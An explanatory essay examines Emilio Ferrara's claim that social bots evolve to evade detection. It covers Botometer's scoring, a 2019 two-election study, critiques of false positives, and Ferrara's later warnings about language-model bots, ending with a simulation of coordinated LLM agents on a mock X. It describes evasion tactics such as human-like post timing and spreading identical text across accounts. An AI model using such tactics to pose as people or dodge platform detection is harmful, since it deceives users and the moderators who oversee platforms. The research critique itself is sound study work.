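# Emilio Ferrara on social bots that evolve to evade detection

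## Social bots, bot detection and the idea of an arms race

A social bot is a social media account controlled entirely or mostly by software. The software may post on a schedule, repost what other accounts write, follow people or answer their questions. Many of these accounts are harmless and openly automated, such as news feeds and automatic customer-service replies. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) gives the simple example of the Twitter account @big_ben_clock, which tweeted every hour, like the bell. Other bots pose as people. "The Rise of Social Bots" (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes a small group of them that posted thousands of tweets during the 2010 US midterm elections, linking to a website that smeared a Senate candidate in Delaware. Bots made with harmless intentions can also do harm. After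 the Boston Marathon bombing, simple reposting bots helped spread false accusations.

Emilio Ferrara is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. He helped build one of the first public tools for detecting social bots, and he measured their part in Twitter discussion of the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections. Since 2014 he has argued that bots and detectors are in an arms race, in which the bots that act more like people last. His main evidence is a 2019 study of accounts active in two US elections.

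Researchers define social bots differently. In the 2014 paper, a social bot must imitate humans. Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, requires only that software predominantly control the account, and Yang and colleagues accept control "in part". They also concede that the field has no agreed operational definition, which matters because every count of bots depends on how people label accounts.

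### How a detector turns an account into a score

In most of Ferrara's election work, the labels came from Botometer, a Twitter bot detector that Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Botometer no longer runs; Civic Tech Field Guide's *Botometer* entry lists it as "put to rest". It was a supervised classifier, a program that learns a distinction from examples people have already sorted.

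In 2011 James Caverlee's team at Texas A&M University ran Twitter accounts that posted gibberish, reasoning that no human would want to follow them. Thousands of accounts did, and the team found on inspection that these were bots. Ferrara and colleagues trained the first version of the detector on about 15,000 of these bots and 16,000 human accounts. The training data for later versions also included fake followers bought from vendors, spam bots and accounts that researchers had labelled by hand.

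The program then took each account's 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mentioned the account, and computed 1,150 numerical features. The number of features rose to 1,209 in 2018. The features fall into six groups.

| Group | Features in 2014 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 56 | language, location, date of creation |
| Friends | 208 | how many followers and posts the account's contacts have |
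| Network | 112 | position in the web of retweets, mentions and shared hashtags |
| Timing | 24 | average time between two consecutive posts |
| Language | 411 | frequency of verbs, nouns and adverbs |
| Sentiment | 339 | happiness and other emotion scores of the text |

A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, scored each account. Each tree applies a series of tests to some of the account's features and classifies it as "bot" or "human". The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot, a number between 0 and 1. The researcher then picked a threshold and labelled every account that scored above it a bot.

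A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. To get that chance one also has to know how common bots are. Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule, where S is the score:

P(bot | S) = P(bot) × P(S | bot) / P(S)

They put P(bot), the share of all Twitter accounts that are bots, at 15%. At that rate, an account with a score twice as common among bots as among humans still has only about a 26% chance of being a bot, because humans are so much more numerous.

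Researchers have to choose the threshold themselves. Pew Research Center used 0.43 in its study of Twitter bots; 0.5 was the most common choice, and some studies used 0.7 or 0.8. The choice can reverse a result. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple stock. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets when the threshold was 0.5, but a larger share of the Apple tweets when it was 0.7.

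The usual threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.3 with version 3, in May 2018, because the scale had changed. Raw scores had clustered in the middle of the range, which made most accounts look like doubtful cases. The team fitted a curve that spread the scores out, so that each one roughly matched the proportion of bots among training accounts with that score. The curve changed the scores but kept the accounts in the same order, and according to Ferrara, 0.3 on the new scale corresponds to 0.5 on the old. Anyone who kept using 0.5 would have counted fewer bots in 2018 merely because of the new scale. Taken literally, though, a recalibrated 0.3 means that only about three in ten training accounts with that score were bots, so the threshold is lenient. Ferrara reports that a higher threshold did not substantially change his results on the 2018 midterms.

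Researchers dispute how accurate Botometer's labels were, but its makers and critics agree that a supervised detector struggles to detect kinds of bot that are missing from its training data. *Detection of Novel Social Bots* (2020), the paper behind version 4, reports that performance drops severely on behaviour absent from that data, and that the new labels needed to fix this are expensive.

### The argument in "The Rise of Social Bots"

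That weakness is central to the argument of "The Rise of Social Bots", which Ferrara and his co-authors posted as a preprint in 2014 and published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2016. Early bots, they write, did little except post automatically, and trivial checks were enough to find them. Ferrara's 2019 overview adds that primitive bots posted around the clock or at short, regular intervals, which made them easy to detect. Later bots were harder to find. They filled out their profiles with material from the web and timed their posts to match people's daily patterns of quiet and activity. Some held conversations, and some copied a real person's habits and approached that person's friends.

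The paper gives one piece of direct evidence for this change. Ferrara and his colleagues repeated Caverlee's trap in 2013, with more sophisticated variants, and caught only a handful of bots. They also knew of recent bots that their own detector missed, which is unsurprising because its training examples dated from 2011.

In the closing paragraphs, the authors write that as detectors improve, "we expect an arms race similar to that observed for spam". They think it will end only when bots are caught early and reliably enough to push "the cost of deception" too high. Detectors do not need to be perfect if they find bots so early that running them is unprofitable. Until then, operators have a reason to keep changing their bots.

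The comparison with spam makes the forecast somewhat plausible. Ferrara's *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) credits the contest between spammers and filters with technical progress on both sides. It also says that, beyond anecdotes, nobody has a systematic way to survey what AI-driven spam bots can do. The 2014 forecast includes no measurement of bots responding to a detector. The failed trap comes closest to such evidence, but it has several possible explanations. Operators may have taught their bots to avoid such accounts, Twitter may have removed the naive bots, or following strangers at random may have gone out of use.

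### Mimicry, selection, adaptation and arms race

An invented example shows how these explanations differ. Suppose that a platform has 100 bots. Sixty post 200 times a day and forty post 10 times a day, while the average human user posts 8 times. If the platform bans the sixty more active bots, the average bot goes from 124 posts a day to 10, which is close to the human figure, even though no operator has changed any code. This change is due to selection, because the ban removed only the conspicuous bots.

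Now suppose that the platform hasn't banned anyone yet, and that the operators of the sixty, expecting a ban, cut their bots to 10 posts a day. The average falls by the same amount, but this time the cause is adaptation, a change operators make to avoid detection. Either way, the bots end up resembling people on this feature. Mimicry means this resemblance, whatever its cause. It would also increase if the bots stayed the same and people began to post more.

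An arms race takes longer because each side keeps responding to the other's changes. Once posting volume no longer helps the platform find bots, it looks for accounts that repost the same message within minutes of each other. Operators then stagger the reposts, the platform builds a detector for staggered reposts, and operators change tactics again.

A researcher can establish mimicry from a single snapshot, unless the detector used the compared feature to label the accounts, because the comparison would then be circular. To show selection, a researcher needs records of both the removed accounts and the survivors, and has to check that the quiet survivors were quiet all along. To show adaptation, a researcher needs to observe the same accounts or operators at two dates, which is why the 2019 study followed accounts from one election to the next. The researcher also needs a reason to connect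 the change with detection, since a new client or new posting software could produce it too. Showing an arms race requires evidence of dated moves by both sides over more than one round, with signs that each move provoked the next.

Researchers do not always keep to these distinctions. Yang and colleagues, for instance, wrote in a 2019 paper that bots "continuously evolve in response to efforts by platforms to eliminate them". This is a causal claim, and a count of human-looking bots is not enough to support it.

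### The evidence before 2019

Ferrara's baseline comes from work with Alessandro Bessi on the 2016 US presidential election, which he summarises in his 2019 overview. They collected 20.7 million tweets posted by nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October 2016. Twitter's limits on data requests made it impractical to score every account, so they used Botometer to score the 50,000 most active, which made up about 2% of the users but posted about 60% of the tweets. With a threshold of 0.5, Botometer labelled 7,183 of these accounts as bots and about 40,000 as human, and left 2,654 undecided.

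People replied far more to other humans than to these bots, and Ferrara guesses that unsophisticated bots could not say anything worth answering. But people retweeted bots and humans at about the same rate. Bots could therefore spread a message without holding a conversation, so operators who wanted reach may have had little need for a more convincing imitation. The sample also leans towards bots that posted heavily, because a bot that posted at a modest human rate would rarely have made the top 50,000.

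Pozzana and Ferrara (2018), in *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, looked for differences on a finer scale. They took more than 16 million tweets from the two weeks before the final round of the 2017 French election and used Botometer to label about 19,000 accounts as bots and 290,000 as human, excluding doubtful cases. They divided each account's tweets into sessions, or runs of posts less than an hour apart, and compared sessions of 20 to 25 posts. As a session went on, humans retweeted more, replied more and mentioned more people, and their own tweets got shorter. Bots showed no such trend. Pozzana and Ferrara suggest that over a session humans perform less well and are increasingly drawn to social interaction, and that neither change affects software.

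Botometer did not use sessions as a feature, so this comparison avoids the circularity problem. Bots resembled humans in the overall spread of their inter-tweet times (the time between two consecutive posts by the same account), with many short gaps and a few very long ones. But the bots' gaps clustered much more strongly at round values such as 10, 15 and 30 minutes, as one would expect from a timer. Pozzana and Ferrara say, citing earlier work, that sophisticated bots draw their gaps from human-like distributions to avoid detection. Their own data cover two weeks, which is too short to test this. When a journal published the study in 2020, Silicon Republic quoted Ferrara as saying that bots "continuously improve to mimic" human behaviour, which is a claim about change over years.

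The study also suggests how bot detection might improve. Adding three facts about sessions to a simple classifier raised its AUC, the chance that it rates a random bot tweet as more bot-like than a random human tweet, from 83% to as much as 97%. The gain is probably overstated, because the test data included tweets used to train the classifiers.

Like Ferrara's group, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues described an arms race in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), but they studied different accounts. One of their three groups of bots consisted of almost 1,000 accounts that a marketing firm ran for a candidate in the 2014 mayoral election in Rome. Each had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations or songs a day. Whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all of them retweeted it within minutes. The other two groups advertised a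 mobile app and goods on Amazon.

Between 95% and 99.6% of the bots in these three groups still existed when the researchers checked, about the same as for genuine users (96.5%), compared with 1% of a set of cruder bots that posted scam links. Paid volunteers recognised older kinds of spam bot 91% of the time, but fewer than 24% of the bots in these three groups. Comparing accounts with one another did work. The reasoning is that a group with a common goal leaves traces of it, even if each member looks human. One method writes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for long stretches that accounts share. It classified about 98% of accounts correctly in a test on the Rome bots mixed with genuine users.

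Cresci and colleagues present their bots as a new generation that replaced an older one. The survival figures are good evidence that Twitter removed conspicuous bots and left discreet ones alone, which is what selection requires. The claim that one generation replaced the other is less well supported. By the paper's figures, the Amazon bots' accounts dated from 2011 on average, while those of the scam-link bots, which count as "traditional", dated from 2014. Creation dates are an imperfect guide, since an operator may put an old account to a new use, but they suggest that crude and careful bots existed at the same time and that Twitter was catching only the crude ones.

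## What the 2019 study of two elections found

*Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections*, published in the journal *First Monday* in September 2019, compared how the same accounts behaved when tweeting about the 2016 US presidential election and the 2018 midterms. Neither Cresci's team nor Pozzana and Ferrara compared the same accounts across years. Luca Luceri, who worked at two Swiss universities, was the first author. His co-authors were Ashok Deb, Silvia Giordano and Ferrara, who was the corresponding author.

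### The accounts and their tweets

The study combines two collections of tweets that Ferrara's group gathered with different search terms. For 2016, the group searched Twitter every ten seconds for 23 hashtags and keywords. Five concerned Donald Trump (#donaldtrump, #trump2016, #neverhillary, #trumppence16 and #trump) and four concerned Hillary Clinton (#hillaryclinton, #imwithher, #nevertrump and #hillary). The rest covered the debates and two minor candidates, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein.

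The 2018 search terms were "2018midtermelections", "2018midterms", "elections", "midterm" and "midtermelections", none of which named a candidate. Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) describe the collection in *Red Bots Do It Better*, an earlier paper on the midterms alone. They took matching tweets from Twitter's live stream between 6 October and 19 November 2018, continuing for two weeks after election day because several races were still undecided. The broad terms also caught tweets about elections in Cameroon and college midterm exams, which the researchers removed along with duplicates and non-English tweets. This left about 2.6 million tweets from 997,406 accounts.

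Luceri and colleagues found 278,181 accounts that appeared in both collections and cut these to almost 245,000. The data consist of 8,383,611 tweets from 2016 and 660,296 from 2018.

In January 2019 the researchers ran Botometer once on every account and labelled 12.6% of them, about 31,000, as bots. Each account has the same label for both years, although its score is based on how the account looked after the second election.

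Bots were less common in this group than in the 2018 collection as a whole, where the researchers labelled 21.1% of accounts as bots, using a threshold of 0.3. One likely reason is that an account had to last from 2016 to 2018 to be in both collections, and many bots do not last that long. Twitter was removing accounts at the time, and Luceri and colleagues found that it had suspended 99.4% of the 35,029 accounts in the 2018 collection for which Botometer returned no score.

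### Timing

Ferrara most often supports his argument with the result on inter-tweet times. For each group and each election, the researchers plotted how common gaps of each length were. The data include only tweets that matched the search terms, so a gap is the time between two tweets about the election, even if the account posted other tweets in between.

In 2016 the curves for bots and humans differed clearly for gaps of 10 minutes to 3 hours. In 2018 they were similar. A difference in that range could plausibly reveal automation, because that is about how long a person puts the phone down to do something else, while a scheduled program keeps running.

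However, the curves describe whole groups and can hide finer patterns. For example, the French bots that Pozzana and Ferrara studied had gaps with a human-like spread, but the gaps still clustered at round values. Similar curves in 2018 therefore do not show that the bots had stopped using timers.

### What the accounts posted

The researchers also counted original tweets, retweets, replies and mentions by bots and by people in each year. Bots mostly retweeted in 2016 but did so much less in 2018. People also retweeted less, and they replied more, which Luceri and colleagues interpret as a growing readiness to discuss ideas instead of just passing them on.

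Although retweeting fell, retweets still made up 72% of the tweets in the full 2018 collection, which includes accounts that were absent in 2016. Replies made up about 10%. Bots in that collection also remained more active than people. The accounts labelled as bots were 21.1% of the total but posted 30.6% of the tweets. The difference was largest among conservative accounts, where bots averaged 7.4 tweets each and humans 3.9. Liberal bots averaged 3.5 and liberal humans 2.5. These figures cover a wider population than the two-election study, but they suggest that even if bots had come to resemble people in when they posted, many still stood out by how much they posted.

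Bots also reused their own text less often, in 2.4% of their tweets in 2018 compared with 5% in 2016, while it became more common for several bots to post the same text. If twenty bots each post a slogan once, instead of one bot posting it twenty times, no single account looks odd, but a comparison of the accounts will reveal the shared text. This change could help bots against a detector that judges accounts one at a time, as Botometer did. It would not help against coordination detection, which looks for groups of accounts that act together and which had worked for Cresci's team on the Rome bots.

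Seven of the ten bot posts that humans retweeted most in 2018 were polls. People answer a poll by clicking an option, so a bot can use one to draw them in without having to hold a conversation. Defense One's *Twitter Bots Are Becoming More Human-Like* (2019) described this in its headline summary as bots now "gathering intelligence", which goes well beyond the evidence. Twitter shows the person who posts a poll only the totals, not who voted for what. The ten posts are also a tiny selection, chosen by how often humans retweeted them, so they do not show that polls were a large part of what bots posted.

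In the last of these comparisons, the humans whom bots retweeted were less central in the retweet network in 2018 than in 2016. Centrality measures how well connected an account is, so a politician whom thousands of accounts retweet is more central than a private user with a few retweets from friends. Other researchers had described a different strategy in the Catalan independence referendum, where bots targeted influential people. Operators may have chosen to retweet ordinary users to make their bots look more ordinary. But a simple program that retweets anything containing a given keyword would also retweet many obscure accounts, so the drop in centrality alone is not evidence of greater sophistication.

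### Granger causality

The researchers also used a method called Granger causality to test whether bot and human activity were linked over time. It tests whether the history of one series of numbers helps to forecast another. For example, one forecast of today's number of human tweets might use only the numbers of human tweets on the previous five days, while a second also uses the numbers of bot tweets on those days. If the second forecast is better by more than chance would explain, bot tweets are said to "Granger-cause" human tweets. The test can also be run in reverse, to see whether human tweets help to forecast bot tweets.

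With a lag of five days, the standard test compares two equations, where y is the series to be forecast, x is the other series and t is the day:

1. y(t) = a + b₁y(t−1) + … + b₅y(t−5) + error
2. y(t) = a + b₁y(t−1) + … + b₅y(t−5) + c₁x(t−1) + … + c₅x(t−5) + error

The computer fits both equations to the data and adds up the squares of their errors, which gives E₁ for the first equation and E₂ for the second. If n is the number of days forecast, the test statistic is

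F = [(E₁ − E₂) / 5] / [E₂ / (n − 11)]

The 5 is the number of added terms, and the 11 is the number of coefficients in the second equation. Adding terms always reduces the error a little, even if they are irrelevant, but F tends to be close to 1 when they are.

One of the study's main results, for a lag of five days, was F = 3.51 with p = 0.02. The extra history therefore reduced the error about three and a half times as much as irrelevant numbers typically would. If the extra history were useless, an F at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a link, and it weakens as a researcher tests more pairs of series and lags, because some tests will pass by luck.

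Despite its name, the test shows whether one series predicts another, not whether it causes it. Suppose bots post about a debate the same evening, and most people post about it over the next two days, after reading the news. Bot activity would then predict human activity even if nobody had seen a bot's tweet, because the debate prompted both. The test also works on a scale of days, whereas the resemblance in inter-tweet times is on a scale of minutes and hours. Even if one series predicted the other well, that would not show that bots had copied people's timing.

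### How the claim grew stronger

In the body of the article, Luceri and colleagues write that the timing result "might suggest" that some bots have been refined to emulate human timing, and they call the growing sophistication of bots a hypothesis. They report mimicry and offer adaptation as a possible explanation for it.

In their abstract they go further, writing that bots changed the volume and timing of their activity "to better mimic humans and avoid detection". This states adaptation as a finding and includes a motive, which nobody can infer from a curve of inter-tweet times.

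In the overview chapter he posted in October 2019, Ferrara calls the timing signatures of bots and humans in 2018 "indistinguishable" in the part on the two elections, but writes in his conclusions only that bots "may have evolved". He refers to statistical testing to support the stronger wording, but gives neither the test nor its result. Similar curves don't show that the two groups are indistinguishable, because a test may find no difference simply for lack of data. The chapter also gives two different figures for the share of bots, 12.6% in the body and 12.1% in the conclusions.

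The university's press release has the boldest wording. In a passage quoted by Defense One, Ferrara wrote that the study "further corroborates" the idea that bots and the algorithms that detect them are in an arms race. He explained that as companies do more to stifle automated accounts, bots evolve to mimic human strategies. An arms race involves two sides responding to each other, but the study measured only how accounts behaved, not what companies did to detect them.

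Other writers then repeated the finding without its qualification. MediaWell's *Algorithms, Automation, and Misinformation* (2020), a research review from the Social Science Research Council, cites the study as part of "abundant evidence" that bots have evolved. It says the researchers concluded that some bots "have been refined to emulate human timing", and omits the study's qualifier, "might suggest".

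## Does the study show bots adapting to detection?

The 2019 study is evidence of bots adapting to detection only if four premises hold:

1. The accounts that Botometer labelled as bots really were bots.
2. Those accounts became more like people between 2016 and 2018.
3. The change was in the accounts' behaviour and not just in the way the researchers collected tweets.
4. Operators made the change because someone was detecting their bots.

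### Were the labelled accounts bots?

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran version 3 of Botometer every night from 3 March to 2 June 2019, shortly after Luceri's team had scored its accounts. Their 4,134 accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, self-declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's makers had sorted by hand. A randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 85% of the time.

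Most Twitter users are human, so even if Botometer mislabels only a small share of them, many of the accounts it labels as bots can be people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser weighted their sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots, the share that Botometer's makers assumed. Of the accounts that then scored above 0.76, 41% were people, and about 80% of the bots scored below that threshold. Botometer did much better with American politicians than with German ones, which favors its use in a study of US elections. But Luceri and colleagues used thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, which mislabel more people as bots than 0.76 does. They also ran Botometer only once, although in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's three months of nightly tests, 27% of the self-described bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others.

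In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary research. They first repeated a study of the followers of German political parties. Botometer gave 270,572 of the 521,991 followers a score above 0.76. Gallwitz and Kreil ranked these by score, took every 2,500th account and checked its posts, conversations, posting times and apps. All 109 accounts were false alarms. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and long inactivity was another common reason for a high score.

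Their second check is closer to the 2019 study, because every account had tweeted about a particular subject. Adam Dunn and colleagues had used Botometer to label as bots 197,971 accounts that posted about vaccines, and shared the list. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of these, of which 11 no longer existed. They found that 116 of the remaining 121 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. The owners included a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five accounts were harmless bots.

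Gallwitz and Kreil also report that Botometer classified 47% of members of Congress as bots in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that Botometer's makers had added these politicians to the training data. The new scale introduced in May 2018 probably contributed too, because it made a score of 0.5 harder to reach.

Botometer's makers replied to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one who had, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, list accounts from the critics' study among the training data for version 4. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree that this version performs better, but it came out too late for the 2019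 study.

Gallwitz and Kreil drew a sharper reply from Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's makers, in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They object that the pair condemned a whole field after testing one tool. They also say that Gallwitz and Kreil counted partly automated accounts as human, although many detectors define them as bots, and sometimes ignored suspended accounts. They cite cases where platforms independently removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots.

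The objection about definitions is partly valid for people who cross-posted from Instagram, but it doesn't justify the vaccine labels, because 116 of those accounts showed no automation. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, 88% of the sample would have been human. A better objection is that a hand check will miss a bot that imitates a person well, just as Cresci's paid volunteers missed the newer spam bots. Gallwitz and Kreil partly addressed this problem by tracing many of the accounts to real, named people.

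Ferrara's survey, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), repeats a statement by Botometer's makers that the tool "has been extensively validated in the field". The statement is supported by the number of researchers who have used Botometer, which shows that the tool is popular but not that it is accurate. Ferrara reports that the labels for the 2018 midterms were of reasonable quality when checked manually, but he gives no error rate.

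Many of the study's 31,000 "bots" were probably people. Luceri and colleagues found the same result at every threshold they tried, which addresses the suspicion that they picked a convenient one. It doesn't resolve the problem of false positives, because Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found many at a threshold of 0.76.

However, mislabelling alone does not explain the main result. If 40% of the labelled bots were people who behaved like everyone else, the difference between the groups would shrink to about 60% of its true size in both years, because each account kept the same label. Something else must have changed to explain why the labelled accounts differed from people in 2016 but not in 2018.

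Mislabelling could still be part of such an explanation. Botometer tends to give inactive accounts high scores, so a person who tweeted heavily about Trump and Clinton and then lost interest might have received the "bot" label in January 2019. In the data, that person would look like a bot that had learned to tweet less.

### Did the accounts become more like people?

The timing result supports this premise, as the two curves were clearly different in 2016 and similar in 2018. Ferrara adds in his overview that in 2018 the feelings bots expressed about candidates were closer to those people expressed. In 2016, bots that tweeted about Trump posted almost nothing negative. But he gives no figures for 2018, and the researchers used partisan search terms such as #neverhillary only in 2016, which may have drawn in more heated tweets that year.

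The mix of original tweets, retweets and replies does not support the premise. One way to compare two mixes is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between bots' and people's shares of each type of post)

If bots' posts were 50% retweets and 50% original, while people's were 40% retweets and 60% original, each share would differ by 10 percentage points. The distance would also be 10 points, or 0.10, which is the share of bots' posts that would have to change type for the two mixes to match.

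Luceri and colleagues do not calculate this distance, but it follows from the percentages they publish:

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | about 14 points | about 14 points |
| Half of the sum | 7 points | 7 points |
| Total variation distance | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Difference in replies alone | 2 points | 6 points |

Bots' behavior differed from people's as much in 2018 as in 2016, and the gap in replies was wider. Bots retweeted less, but so did people, so that gap did not narrow. A new subject or new search terms could explain the drop in both groups. If bots were learning to pass as human, we would also expect their replies to show it, since a convincing reply is harder to automate than a retweet.

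### Did the behaviour change, or only the data?

The accounts were the same in both years, but the search terms differed. The 2018 search would have missed a tweet attacking a Senate candidate by name unless the tweet also contained a general term such as "midterm".

The number of tweets collected per account fell steeply. This calculation, too, uses the study's totals and is not in the study itself:

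- 2016: 8,383,611 tweets ÷ 245,000 accounts ≈ 34 per account
- 2018: 660,296 tweets ÷ 245,000 accounts ≈ 2.7 per account

The narrower search must account for some of the fall, though people may well have cared less about the midterms too. The narrower search also directly affects the timing result. If someone tweets at noon, 12:20 and 12:40 and the middle tweet lacks a search term, two 20-minute gaps become one 40-minute gap.

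Missing tweets can also make a bot and a person look alike. A bot might post every 30 minutes on a timer, while a person posts at random moments, also every 30 minutes on average. In a complete collection of their tweets, all of the bot's gaps between tweets last between 10 minutes and 3 hours, compared with 71% of the person's (e^(−10/30) − e^(−180/30)).

If only one tweet in ten, at random, contains a search term, the difference between the two accounts shrinks from 29 points to 5, even though neither has changed its habits. A gap in the bot's collected tweets lasts 3 hours or less if at least one of its next six tweets matches, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The person's average gap rises to 300 minutes, so the person's share becomes e^(−10/300) − e^(−180/300), or 42%.

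Real accounts post in bursts and are less tidy than this, so the example shows only that sparse data could produce the study's result. Anyone with the original tweets could check whether it did by deleting 2016 tweets at random until each account had about as many as in 2018, then redrawing the curves. If bots and people still differed clearly in 2016, sparse data would not be the explanation.

The dates are another problem. According to the study's preprint, the 2016 collection ran from 16 September to 21 October, so it ended before the period the authors say they compared was over. Ferrara's overview gives the same dates. If they are right, the 2016 tweets stop 18 days before the vote and cover the weeks of the televised debates, while the 2018 tweets cover the final month and the two weeks after the vote. Bots and people may well post differently during debates than after a result. The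 preprint also puts the 2016 collection at 42.1 million tweets, while the overview puts it at 20.7 million. Data cleaning may explain the difference, or the study may have used a larger collection than the one whose dates it gives.

Botometer's use of timing to score accounts works in the study's favour. The spread of an account's inter-tweet times was among the five most informative features for recognising fake followers. Luceri and colleagues ran Botometer in January 2019, when an account's latest 200 tweets would often have included some from around the midterms. Accounts with odd timing in late 2018 were therefore more likely to be labelled bots, which should have made the difference between bots and people larger in 2018, but the difference nearly disappeared. It is hard to say how much this strengthens the study's result, because only a small share of Botometer's features measured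 timing and the score drew on all of an account's recent tweets, not only those about the election.

### Did detection cause the change?

Following the same accounts was the study's best decision, because it makes selection a less likely explanation. If Twitter had merely removed the bots with conspicuous timing, the surviving bots would already have looked human in 2016, but they did not.

Selection could still exaggerate the change. Suppose 50 of 100 bots get new posting software for reasons unrelated to detection, and it happens to make their timing more human. Twitter then bans 45 of the 50 that kept the old software. Of the 55 survivors, 50 have changed, so nearly all the bots seem to have adapted, when only half changed and none did so to avoid a ban. The study also leaves out every bot created after 2016, and those could have been cruder or more refined than the old ones.

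There is some evidence that platforms were pressuring operators. Ferrara writes that after the US Senate's investigation of Russian interference, platforms reportedly worked harder to find and suspend inauthentic accounts. His overview reports about 40,000 inactive accounts in the 2018 collection, slightly more than the earlier paper on the midterms, and Twitter had suspended nearly all of them. That is roughly one suspension for every five or six accounts in the collection that Botometer labelled as bots.

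These suspensions are weak evidence about the cause, though. They happened after the accounts had tweeted about the midterms, so they cannot have prompted the behaviour in those tweets. Ferrara treats the suspended accounts as bots, but Twitter also suspended people for reasons such as abuse. The bots in the two-election comparison are by definition ones that Twitter had not removed, and nobody measured whether their operators had lost other accounts or knew of the crackdown.

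These bots' operators had at least two ways to learn what detectors looked for, but there is no record of them using either. Anyone with a Twitter account could check a bot's score on Botometer's website, and Pozzana and Ferrara had made their findings on posting sessions public in February 2018.

Ferrara's own work suggests another explanation. His group found that hundreds of bots from the 2016 US election were active again in the 2017 French election, and he raised the possibility of a black market in reusable political bots. If an account is sold, its timing may change because the buyer runs different software. The buyer might have chosen that software to avoid detection or because it was cheap.

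The study compares two snapshots taken two years apart, so it can't show exactly when the bots' timing changed, which a researcher would need to know to connect the change with detection. Detection would be a likely cause if the timing had shifted within weeks of a wave of suspensions, and more among operators who had lost accounts than among those who had not.

### Could anyone repeat the study?

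Researchers can no longer collect data from X, formerly Twitter, as they once did, because it ended their free access in 2023. Cresci and colleagues point out that this hurt researchers much more than bot operators, who can run accounts from cheap phones without using the official data interface. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but the resulting programmes offer much less than Twitter once did, and their approval procedures are opaque.

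Archived tweets may be more useful, because each one includes the account's profile as it was when researchers collected the tweet. Yang and colleagues describe BotometerLite, a simpler detector that needs only this profile. With such a detector, Ferrara's group could label each account separately for 2016 and 2018 without using timing. They would still need to check the labels by hand, and the change in search terms would remain a problem.

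Other archives cover more than two dates. Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Bots Don’t Sit Still*, examined 2.8 million tweets by 2,615 promotional bots, collected between 2009 and 2020. Researchers could use such a long series to check whether bots changed their behaviour after known crackdowns. But these bots advertised things instead of discussing elections, and they come from standard collections of known bots, so bots that escaped notice are missing. Researchers also study bots on Reddit, as in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026), although Reddit, too, has restricted free access to its data.

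## Ferrara's later claims about bots driven by language models

In his 2019 overview, Ferrara also warned about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write new text. He wrote that models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, made it easy to program bots that post "genuine-looking short texts". He thought operators might already be able to automate the writing almost completely. He wrote that it was "yet to be determined" whether anyone could win the arms race.

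He gave no example of a bot that used GPT-2, and the one study he cited on how hard it is to tell such bots from people came out in 2016, three years before the model did. Bots in his two-election study rarely conversed, with replies rising only from about 2% of their posts in 2016 to 3% in 2018. Those figures predate GPT-2, so they don't contradict his warning, but they suggest that a language model could change bots' replies most, which are harder to automate than retweets.

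After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Ferrara returned to the subject in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, which he published in *First Monday* in June 2023 and posted as a preprint in October 2026. He states as fact that there is an arms race in which evasion tactics evolve along with detection techniques, but the paper is a review with no new data. He writes only that bots "may" change in response to detection, and he recommends research on whether they do. He cites a paper on the 2018 midterms and another on Russian trolls in support of that sentence. The reference list omits the two-election study, his most direct evidence.

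In the paper, Ferrara predicts that text will become a weaker clue, so he wants detectors to combine it with network signals (who interacts with whom) and behavioural signals, such as when accounts post. For the same reason, he suggests creating training data with generative agents, which are simulated characters that use a language model to plan, remember and talk to one another.

By January 2026 his emphasis had moved away from detection. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that detectors of AI-made content remain imperfect and that people can remove or bypass watermarks. He concludes that courts, banks and newsrooms need provenance, a reliable record of where a piece of content came from, and must redesign procedures that rely on a familiar face or voice. A better imitation can help a forger get past a detector, but it does not supply the proof of origin that a provenance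 check requires.

Ferrara supports this with cases from 2023 to 2025. In one, an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a video meeting with colleagues who turned out to be fabricated. Such cases show that AI-made deception has gotten past routine checks, but not whether detectors are getting worse at catching bots. The paradox in the title is a prediction that people may come to dismiss all digital evidence, even when it is genuine.

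### A simulated influence campaign

Ferrara's group has since used generative agents to study how bots might work together. For *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, including Luceri and Ferrara, built a small simulation of X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The Web Conference accepted the paper for 2026.

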